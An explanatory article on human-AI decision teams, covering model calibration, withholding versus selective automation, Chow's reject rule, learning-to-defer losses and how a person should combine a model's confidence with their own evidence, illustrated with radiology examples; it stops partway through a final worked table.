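# Showing a Model's Uncertainty or Acting on It in Human-AI Teams

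## Two uses of a model's confidence

In a human-AI team, people and a predictive model share a stream of decisions, such as when a radiologist works with an image classifier or a content moderator works with a filter. Most such models produce a probability along with each answer, and a designer can use it in two ways. The designer can show the probability to the person who decides, to help them judge how much to trust the answer, or have software act on it, accepting the model's answer when the probability is high and leaving the case to a person when it is low. The use that produces more correct decisions may not be the one that leaves people better able to notice and correct the model's mistakes.

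If a model assigns a 70% probability of disease to a chest scan, its answer is "disease" and its confidence, meaning its own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, is 70%. (If it assigned a 10% probability of disease, its answer would be "no disease" and its confidence would be 90%.) A hospital could show the 70% to the radiologist next to the scan. It could hide the model's output, because 70% is not very high, and have the radiologist read the scan unaided. Or it could send the radiologist only uncertain scans like this one and let the software report the clearer ones by itself. How well each option works depends first on how reliable the model's confidence is.

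### Calibration and confident errors

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that average confidence was 88%, while only 79% of answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on the easiest sets.

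Outsiders can seldom see the internal probabilities of commercial models, so researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number with each answer. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and four-option questions. They scored each model by the mean squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

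Newer models still have the problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had AI agents answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents padded with irrelevant files. The table groups answers from two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, by the confidence attached to each answer.

| Model | Answers in group | Mean confidence | Actually right |
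|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| Fable 5 | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Several rows contain only a few answers, and the last column is probably slightly low because the automatic grader failed some correct answers that used an unlisted spelling or date format. Even so, GPT-5.6-sol's confidence numbers have two defects. They are too high, by 17 points in the largest group, but a designer can correct this by reading every 98 as an 81. Nearly all the answers also fall in one confidence band, and relabelling that band can't separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

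Calibration is a property of groups of answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x)). The probability that model f gives to label y for case x must equal the real frequency of y among all the cases that Φ groups with x. How strict this is depends on Φ. If Φ puts every case in one group, a model that outputs 70% for every scan meets this condition in a clinic where 70% of patients are ill, but it is useless for sorting scans. Finer groups help, but *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may output the same 0.7 for an easy sample and a hard one. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), on medical image models, cites evidence that even when the overall calibration error looks small, miscalibration on under-represented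 conditions can make abstention (a model's declining to answer) harmful for those conditions.

Calibration also doesn't eliminate wrong answers given with high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and a rule that accepts everything above 90% lets those errors through. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 and measures the share of each model's errors above it, because the threshold can't catch those errors.

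Better estimates and stricter thresholds make confident errors rarer. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model got about 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Keeping only the most confident 80% of its answers left 25 errors, and keeping the top 35% left none. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), 90% of the top tenth of a language model's answers were right when ranked by the confidence the model wrote down, and 98% when ranked by a newer estimator. In Sánchez's test, however, 72% of the wrong answers from six models carried a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half, but a threshold of 80 would still miss those errors.

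### Full display, withholding and selective automation

The hospital's options correspond to three designs.

Under full display, the radiologist decides every case and always sees the model's prediction and confidence. For example, the radiologist sees "disease, 70%" beside the scan and weighs that against the image.

Under withholding, the radiologist still decides every case, but the system hides the model's prediction when confidence is low, say below 90%. The radiologist sees no prediction for the 70% scan, perhaps just a short notice in its place, but does see one for the next scan, at 96%. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used the notice "the model defers to you" in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

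Under selective automation, the system decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The system sends the 70% scan to the radiologist and reports the 96% scan itself. Nalisnick and colleagues give online content moderation as a working example. A model usually detects the obviously prohibited posts, and ambiguous posts go to a person who can consider their cultural context.

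"Acting on uncertainty" covers both withholding and selective automation. Both rely on deferral, in which the system leaves a case to a person, and both need a rejector, the rule or learned component that picks the cases to defer. The simplest rejector is a confidence threshold, though according to the theory of deferral it is better to also consider how likely the person is to be right. An engineer could build both designs from the same model, with the same threshold and the same coverage (the share of cases the model answers), but they differ greatly in human oversight. A person still decides every case under withholding, including those where the model is confident, whereas selective automation doesn't require anyone to look at the confident cases.

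The field's terms tend to blur the distinction between selective automation and withholding. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, use "selective prediction" for several strands of research. Their formal system is selective automation, because the model's answer is final on every case it does not defer. Jabbour and colleagues use the same name for withholding, in which a system hides predictions from clinicians who still treat every patient themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues divide the field into assistance, delegation and combination (a formula merges the person's answer with the model's), with no separate category for withholding.

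Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a cleaner scheme in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They treat automation and disclosure as separate choices: whether the system decides the confident cases, and whether the person who receives a case sees the model's assessment of it. Selective automation therefore has two versions, depending on whether the radiologist who receives the 70% scan also sees the 70% figure.

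Sorting cases also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes this risk in mammography. If a triage tool puts the suspicious images in one list, radiologists reading that list see more cancers than usual, which may unconsciously change how readily they judge an image to show cancer.

### Automation bias and complementarity

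People who work with a model's advice can give it too much weight or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The product was fictitious and its errors were frequent, so the size of the drop does not carry over directly to tools in clinical use, but experience clearly reduced the effect without eliminating it.

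Following bad advice is an error of commission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also describes errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. These errors matter when a model withholds its advice, because a person may take the lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong. There is some evidence of this in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians missed more needed treatments after a deferral message than they did with no model.

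The opposite fault is under-response, which means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal and colleagues found it in an online fact-checking experiment. When the model was confident, participants who saw its assessment were right less often than if they had copied it.

Both faults bear on complementarity, which occurs when a team does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Researchers usually express it in terms of loss, a measure of error. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) requires the team's loss to be strictly lower than both the person's loss and the model's loss when each works alone. This is hard to achieve when the model is the stronger partner, because a person may improve a great deal with the model's help and still do worse than the model alone. Teams sometimes manage it. In *AI Agents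 for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, found complementarity in all its human-AI teams, and adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the model's confidence.

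### One thousand scans

In an invented example, a hospital receives 1,000 scans. The model is confident about 600 of them and reads 95% of those correctly, but it reads only 65% of the other 400 correctly. Radiologists working alone read 80% of each group correctly. The radiologists alone would therefore read 800 scans correctly, and the model alone would read 570 + 260 = 830 correctly.

Selective automation, with people reading the uncertain scans unaided, gets 570 + 320 = 890 right. Nobody sees the 30 confident errors.

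If radiologists also decide the confident cases, with the model's advice in view, they might catch 10 of the 30 errors but wrongly overrule 40 of the 570 correct answers. They would then get 540 right, more than the 480 they would get alone but fewer than the 570 they would get by copying the model. Withholding advice on the uncertain scans therefore gets 540 + 320 = 860 right. Full display gets the same 540 on the confident scans, but if the weak advice misleads radiologists on 20 of the uncertain ones, the total is 540 + 300 = 840.

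| Arrangement | Right on 600 confident | Right on 400 uncertain | Total right | Scans a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 480 | 320 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 570 | 260 | 830 | 0 |
| Selective automation | 570 | 320 | 890 | 400 |
| Withholding | 540 | 320 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Full display | 540 | 300 | 840 | 1,000 |

All three designs achieve complementarity, full display by only ten scans.

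Other numbers would reverse the order. Withholding beats selective automation only if people catch more confident errors than they overrule correct answers. When the model's confident answers are 95% accurate, there are 19 correct answers for every error, so people have to catch errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they overrule correct answers. The radiologists in the example catch a third of the errors and overrule 7% of the correct answers, a ratio of less than five. If the model's confident answers were right only 81% of the time, as GPT-5.6-sol's were in Sánchez's test, the ratio needed would drop to a little over four, and the same radiologists would put withholding slightly ahead. Full display can also overtake withholding, with 540 + 340 = 880, if the model's weaker predictions draw on something that radiologists overlook and raise the radiologists' accuracy on the uncertain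 scans from 80% to 85%.

The example favors withholding in one respect, since it assumes that people read a deferred scan just as they would without a model. It also gives every error the same weight. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* argues that misclassifying a life-threatening condition should weigh more than an incorrect benign label, and with such weights, ten caught errors could offset forty needless overrides.

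### A yardstick for oversight

Under selective automation, the 30 confident errors remain unless somebody audits the output later. Under withholding, 20 of them still remain, but a radiologist had each one on the screen. How much that helps depends on whether the radiologist could have corrected the error.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A mere observer does not qualify, and neither does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control includes attention. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails no matter how good the controls are.

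Those conditions apply to any system, and the law has its own definitions. Five narrower questions are easier to check when comparing uses of a model's confidence. They leave out intentions, because showing or hiding a confidence score is unlikely to change those much.

1. **Does a person see the case?** Under selective automation the answer is no for every case the system decides, 600 of the 1,000 above.
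2. **Does the person form a judgement of their own?** A prediction on the screen makes it possible to skip this step. A withheld one does not.
3. **Does the person notice when the system is wrong?** The radiologists in the example noticed 10 times out of 30.
4. **Does the person have the time and authority to change the outcome?** A reviewer with a few seconds per scan, or one whose overrides a manager routinely reverses, has pseudo-options.
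5. **Does the person keep the skill to do so?** *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the knowledge that oversight requires with mastery, a matter of how employers design the job. A radiologist who spends years on deferred scans alone gets plenty of hard practice and little sight of ordinary cases, while one who always reads beside a prediction may get little practice at reading without it.

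## Theory: when a system should hand a case to a person

The classic rule for choosing which cases to defer balances the burden of asking a person against the harm of being wrong. C. K. Chow studied the problem in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong report on a scan costs a hospital 4 units and a radiologist's time costs 1. If the model's confidence is p, the model is wrong with probability 1 − p, so letting it answer costs (1 − p) × 4 on average. Handing the scan over costs 1. Handing over is cheaper when (1 − p) × 4 is more than 1, which means when p is below 0.75. In general, the system should hand a case over when

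p < 1 − (cost of asking a person / cost of an error).

The 70% scan goes to the radiologist because an automatic report on it would carry an average loss of 1.2 units. A scan at 80% stays with the model, with an average loss of 0.8 units. The threshold rises with the loss from an error, and would be 0.95 if that loss were 20 units.

The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability of being right. Suppose an error is ten times as bad as asking a person, so that the threshold is 0.90. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol's largest group of answers had an average confidence of 98% and would mostly pass, but only 81% of them were right. Accepting one of these answers would be, on average, about 1.9 times as bad as asking. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing (satellite-type) images, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain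 errors, and got better results with a separate threshold for each class.

Chow's rule also assumes that the person is always right, since its only cost for handing over a case is the fee for asking. If radiologists misread 20% of scans, handing one over costs 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 units, and the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.55. The 70% scan should then stay with the model.

A constant error rate like this one does little harm to the theory, because the designer can add it to the penalty for handing over a case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that a rule with a fixed penalty for handing over is equivalent to one that accounts for the person's errors, provided the person's expected loss is the same on every case. In practice that loss usually varies, because people find some cases harder than others, and the cases that are hard for them are not always hard for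 the model.

### Risk and coverage

Assigning a cost to an error can be difficult. A hospital may find it easier to set a limit, such as errors in at most 2% of the reports that software issues by itself. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model. The aim is to maximize coverage, the share of cases the software handles itself, while keeping the error rate on those cases at or below the limit.

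El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that the field now uses. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f gives an answer and g(x) is 1 if the system accepts that answer for case x and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage is the average of g over all cases. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases:

R(f, g) = E[loss(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)].

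If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. In the example of the 1,000 scans, accepting the 600 confident ones gives 60% coverage and a risk of 30/600, or 5%. Accepting all 1,000 gives 100% coverage and a risk of 17%. Moving the threshold step by step traces the whole risk-coverage curve.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a real example. A model assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database to one of 12 care pathways, and it was usually wrong.

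| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

A hospital with a 2% limit could automate about 90 of these 10,000 cases. That figure is uncertain, because a risk of 1.4% on 90 cases amounts to about one error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) addresses this uncertainty. Its method takes a trained network and a risk level chosen by the user, and rejects enough cases to meet that level with high probability.

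In general, no learner can guarantee zero risk and still answer a useful share of cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the most favorable setting, in which the labels contain no noise and at least one of the rules available to the learner classifies every case correctly. The learner keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If it is infinite, as with the straight lines that could separate two classes, the learner has to reject every case under some data distributions.

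### Calibration and ranking do different jobs

A model's overall accuracy limits how good its curve can be. A perfect ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. For a model that is right on a fraction a of all cases, selective accuracy would then be 100% up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. The hospital's model is right on 83% of scans, so with a perfect ranking it could report 830 of 1,000 scans without an error. When the scans are ranked by its actual confidence scores, the first 600 include 30 errors.

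Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, traced the shortfall to five sources:

- cases that are ambiguous even in principle
- a model too weak for the task
- confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order
- the noise of small samples
- a remainder made up mostly of imperfect training and changes in the data after deployment

Recalibration, such as reading every 98 as an 81, does little to change how cases are ranked. A designer who wants 60% coverage accepts the same cases as before, with the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made the confidence figures more accurate but barely changed the gap to the ideal curve. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because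 it changed the order of the cases.

Chow's rule compares p with a threshold based on how bad a handoff is relative to an error, so the value of p has to be accurate. When a coverage target sets the threshold, p only has to rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct. Full display requires both, since a person reads the value and also uses it to tell strong predictions from weak ones.

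### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always make the accepted answers more accurate. By Doku's theorem, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which answers are more accurate than all the answers above it taken together. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, removes the answers between those values, which raises the accuracy of the remaining answers only if the removed ones were less accurate.

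Doku concedes that this is close to requiring that confidence means what it should. Before deployment, a team can use it as a check by sorting held-out cases into confidence bands and looking for any band that is out of order. Doku found a fault this way in a confidence score built by hand for advertising data. Customers in the low-confidence band bought 9.31% of the time, compared with 6.92% in the middle band. A simple statistical model trained on the same features ordered the bands correctly.

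Doku's more interesting claim is that confidence can fail because of two kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty arises when a system has seen too little data, as with a new user or a rare diagnosis, and a simple count of past observations can detect it. Contextual uncertainty arises because circumstances have changed. A long record can then make the system confident about conditions that no longer hold.

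The evidence comes mainly from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Doku scored confidence by the number of past ratings, dropped the least confident cases, and measured the typical size of the prediction error on the rest. On users new to the system, dropping a quarter of the cases cut the error from 1.057 to 1.012, with an improvement at every step. But when the model learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, dropping 25% of cases raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035, although dropping 10% reduced it to 1.021.

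Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the count of past ratings contains no information about whose tastes have changed. Disagreement among five models was a better signal and reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small increase along the way.

One collection of film ratings is weak evidence for a general law about drift, but Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern. As their test images grew less like the training images, the curves fell further below the ideal. The same happened with tissue images for cancer detection that came from a different hospital system. A hospital that changes its scanner or its mix of patients should therefore expect more confident errors, and staff will not be able to tell from the old threshold that anything is wrong.

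### Comparing the model with the person

Even a good risk-coverage curve describes only the cases the model keeps. Whether the team gains depends on how well the person handles the others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows another illness very well, the model should pass those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

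They called this approach learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the optimal rule for any number of classes. Let p(x) be the best model's chance of being right on case x, and q(x) the person's. If all errors cost the same and asking is free, the team makes the fewest errors when the system defers each case on which

q(x) > p(x).

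If the model has a 0.70 chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 0.65 chance, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75 sends the scan to the radiologist. The learning-to-defer rule leaves it with the model, which would make 30 errors over 100 such scans, compared with the radiologist's 35. If the chances are instead 0.90 for the model and 0.97 for the radiologist, Chow's rule leaves the scan with the model, while the learning-to-defer rule sends it to the radiologist.

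Asking is seldom free, and the theory can include a fee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferral as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where α is the weight of an expert's error and β is the fee. If an expert's error counts the same as a model's, the system should defer when

q(x) − p(x) > cost of asking / cost of an error.

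If the person is always right, q(x) is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. With costs of 1 and 4, the person is worth asking only if they are at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than the model.

That changes the best decision for the 400 uncertain scans in the hospital example. The model reads 65% of them correctly, below the 0.75 threshold, so Chow's rule sends them all to radiologists, who read 80% correctly. The fees come to 400 units and the radiologists' 80 errors cost 320, for a total of 720. The model's 140 errors would have cost 560. At that fee, sending the scans to radiologists costs the hospital 160 units more than relying on the model, even though the radiologists are more accurate.

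The rule assumes that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on how the case arrived. Madras and colleagues make this simplification by treating the decision-maker as a fixed function. But clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments after a deferral message than with no model at all. A designer who measures q(x) on ordinary work may therefore find that it changes once the deferral system is in place.

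The objective also has no term for oversight. It scores each case on either the model's answer or the person's, so a person who spots and reverses an answer the system has accepted doesn't improve the score. A rule can therefore be optimal in this theory even if no person sees any of the model's confident errors.

### Training "defer" as an extra class

A system has to estimate p(x) and q(x) from data. The obvious method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this works with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models. With less flexible models, the classifier may be fitted to cases the person already handles well, at the expense of the others. In their example, the population has two groups, the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can only separate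 classes with a straight line. A classifier trained on everyone is fitted to both groups and may not separate the classes in either. It would be better to leave the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

For that to happen, the classifier and the rejector have to learn together. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to give a network one more output than there are classes and to treat "defer" as the extra class. The network turns its raw scores into shares that add up to 1. Write s(y) for the share it gives to the correct label and s(defer) for the share it gives to deferring. The training loss on one example is

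L = −log s(y) − [m = y] × log s(defer),

where m is the expert's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not.

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the network gives more weight to the correct label. The second term applies only to examples the expert got right, and it shrinks as the network gives more weight to deferring. The two terms compete on those examples because the shares add up to 1. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, so giving more weight to deferring does not reduce the loss.

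Each training example therefore needs the case x, the correct answer y and the expert's own answer m, whereas an ordinary classifier needs only the first two. If the expert has answered only some of the cases, the designer can train another model to predict the expert's errors on the rest, as Mozannar and Sontag did in one experiment.

They proved that the loss is consistent, which means that a network able to represent any function, trained to the minimum on unlimited data, would follow the optimal rule. For the scan on which the model has a 0.70 chance and the radiologist 0.65, the ideal network divides each probability by 1 + 0.65:

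| Output | Probability | Share after dividing by 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.70 | 0.424 |
| No disease | 0.30 | 0.182 |
| Defer | 0.65 | 0.394 |

"Disease" has the largest share, so the model answers, as the rule requires.

Consistency matters in practice. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a loss, adapted from Madras and colleagues, that is not consistent. In an image experiment, the model trained with it learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same.

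### Repairs to the loss

The extra-class loss can give probability estimates above 100%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to display them. A designer estimates the radiologist's chance of being right by dividing the "defer" share by the sum of the other shares, here 0.394 / 0.606 = 0.65. But real networks are imperfect, and nothing keeps the "defer" share below one half. If the network outputs 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%.

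*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) replaced the competing shares with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class and for deferral. The new loss is also consistent, and models trained with it were better calibrated in experiments. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the flaw arose because the earlier loss treated deferral and the ordinary classes symmetrically. Researchers had previously blamed softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into shares. The paper's asymmetric loss keeps softmax and produces valid probabilities.

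A second line of work concerns networks that cannot represent every function, as is true of all real networks. Consistency guarantees little for them. Realizable H-consistency is a separate property that applies to a limited family of models H. If some classifier and rejector in the family would make no errors, minimizing the loss must lead to a pair whose error is close to zero. A loss can have this property without being consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* presents losses with both properties. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves bounds on how far a system can be from the best deferral performance in its family, given how far its training loss is from the minimum. These bounds are more useful to an engineer because training always stops short of the minimum.

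Work in 2026 has moved to more complex settings. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that learn while running and whose experts change, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice to the decision to defer.

### What deferral demands in practice

Even with a better loss, the data needed to train a deferral system may be missing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud detection, where analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that are hardest for the model. Computing the training loss also requires the analysts' answers on the other 95%. Guessing those answers from the reviewed cases is risky because the reviewed cases are not a random sample. The company has the same problem whenever it needs to update the system, since a working deferral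 system collects human answers only on the cases it defers. Correct labels can also be missing, because if an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

The rule also decides each case separately and ignores how many cases people can handle. If one analyst is better than the model and every other analyst on every case, the rule sends that analyst every case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* cites a 2025 conference paper that covers some of these problems, namely missing expert answers and control over how work is divided.

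One objection from Leitão and colleagues is that a classifier trained together with its rejector can neglect the cases likely to be deferred. The gain from joint training comes from this neglect, but the classifier's predictions on those cases may be worthless as advice. A hospital that trains its model this way can't later show radiologists the predictions on deferred scans, and it has no reliable fallback if the radiologists are away. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier on all cases first, then fitting a deferral policy to it. That gives up the gain from specialization but lets the hospital choose between showing the model's confidence and having the system act on it.

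### Information the system cannot see

Even with ample data, a rejector may be unable to find the cases that a person should take. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person and the model are both calibrated for some grouping of cases. They prove that the rejector's estimate of the person's accuracy then leads to the best decisions if and only if the rejector's own groups are fine enough to separate the cases on which the person is better from those on which the model is better.

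Suppose a model reads 80% of both children's and adults' scans correctly, while a radiologist reads 90% of children's scans and 60% of adults' scans correctly. Half the patients are children. A rejector that treats all patients as one group estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 75%, which is correct on average, so it never defers and the team reads 80% of scans correctly. If the rejector separates children from adults, it defers the children's scans to the radiologist, and the team reads 85% correctly.

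The more specialized the person's knowledge, the finer the rejector's groups have to be. In the extreme case, the rejector would learn so much of what the person knows that the person might no longer be needed. Nalisnick and colleagues find one easy way to improve the rejector, which is to also give it the model's output. Madras and colleagues had done this on intuition, but most later systems estimate the person's accuracy from the case alone.

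Now suppose the radiologist's advantage comes from something outside the scan. She reads 90% correctly when she has treated the patient before and 60% when she has not, but the system has no record of which patients she has treated. The figures are the same as before, but the rejector can't separate the two groups however much data it has. It can use only her 75% average, so it keeps every scan and the team loses the extra five points of accuracy. The loss disappears only if, among cases that look alike to the system, the hidden information never changes whether the radiologist or the model is better.

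This result is awkward for learning to defer, because private information is often the reason for involving a person. No person can beat an ideal model on the features that both can see. The theorem does not quantify the loss in any real workplace, which depends on how often private information reverses who is better. Nalisnick and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Better calibration would not remove the problem, since they already assume that both the person and the model are calibrated.

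Merging the person's answer with the model's probabilities avoids this obstacle because the answer reflects some of the hidden information, but the person then has to answer every case. The merged prediction does not preserve the person's calibration. When the person and the model work from the same information, a better-calibrated model can even make the merged prediction worse. In a test on photographs that volunteers had classified, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best merged prediction.

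## Theory: when showing confidence helps the person who decides

Under full display, the person has to combine the model's opinion with their own. An ideal reasoner, who knows how reliable each source is and how the two are related, can always ignore the model's number, so seeing it never makes their decisions worse on average. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure the benefit as the drop in expected loss when someone makes the best use of the model's output on top of what they already know. For common measures of loss, such as squared error, they prove that the real effect of showing the output equals this benefit, which is never negative, minus a penalty for using the output badly. When the penalty is larger than the benefit, the person would do better without the model.

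### Combining two opinions

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a model gives one of them an 80% probability of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. The physician has a finding that the model lacks, and it is three times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. If the finding is independent of the model's evidence, both among ill patients and among healthy ones, the physician can multiply the model's odds by 1/3. This gives odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%, so a physician who treats whenever disease is more likely than not should treat.

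Suppose the physician gives the model's evidence half its proper weight. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so halving its weight means taking the square root of the odds, which turns 4 to 1 into 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 to 3, or 40%, and the physician does not treat. Over 100 such patients, under-response raises the number of wrong decisions from 43 to 57.

A physician with no model would have put the probability at 25% and made the same 57 errors. In general, giving independent, calibrated evidence too little weight can waste its benefit, but it can't make decisions worse than ignoring the evidence would. If the underweighted evidence still changes a decision, the same evidence at full weight would have changed it too.

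Independent evidence is especially valuable when a disease is rare. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and the physician and the model each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

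The rise to 83.1% assumes that the physician and the model judge independently. If both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, and so always agree, the second flag adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%. A physician who takes the agreement as confirmation will put the probability at 83%, and about 93 of every 100 patients treated on that belief will be healthy.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating evidence as entirely new when some of it is already known. Amin and colleagues worked out how this mistake affects a person who estimates a quantity with a model's help. The effect depends mostly on the overlap, which is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is below one half, the model's output always helps, but above one half, a weak model makes the person's estimates worse.

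How weak a model must be to do harm depends on the setting. Suppose the person's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge that everyone starts with, and the overlap is two thirds. By their formulas, the model does harm if it is less than two thirds as precise as the person, and the best design then hides its output. If it is between two thirds and about 1.1 times as precise, the assisted person does better than either the person or the model alone. Above that range, the model does better by itself. With an overlap above three quarters, showing the output is never the best choice.

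These results support both withholding and automation, but they apply to whole models. They don't show which individual predictions a designer should hide. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work.

Software can also double-count evidence that two opinions share, if its formula for merging them assumes they are independent. This is why better calibration did not improve the merged predictions when Nalisnick and colleagues tested such a formula on photographs. Better calibration did improve them on images of skin lesions, when a simulated doctor knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

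### Calibration given the person's own confidence

A calibrated score can mislead even a careful person. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person trusts a higher score at least as much as a lower one. They prove that in infinitely many situations, no decision rule that follows this pattern leads to the best decisions, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence also rises with the true risk.

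In an invented example, a physician marks each of 200 patients as "doubtful" or "suspicious" before seeing the model's score.

| Physician's own view | Model shows 60% | Model shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 48 of 80 ill (60%) | 4 of 20 ill (20%) |
| Suspicious | 12 of 20 ill (60%) | 76 of 80 ill (95%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 ill (60%) | 80 of 100 ill (80%) |

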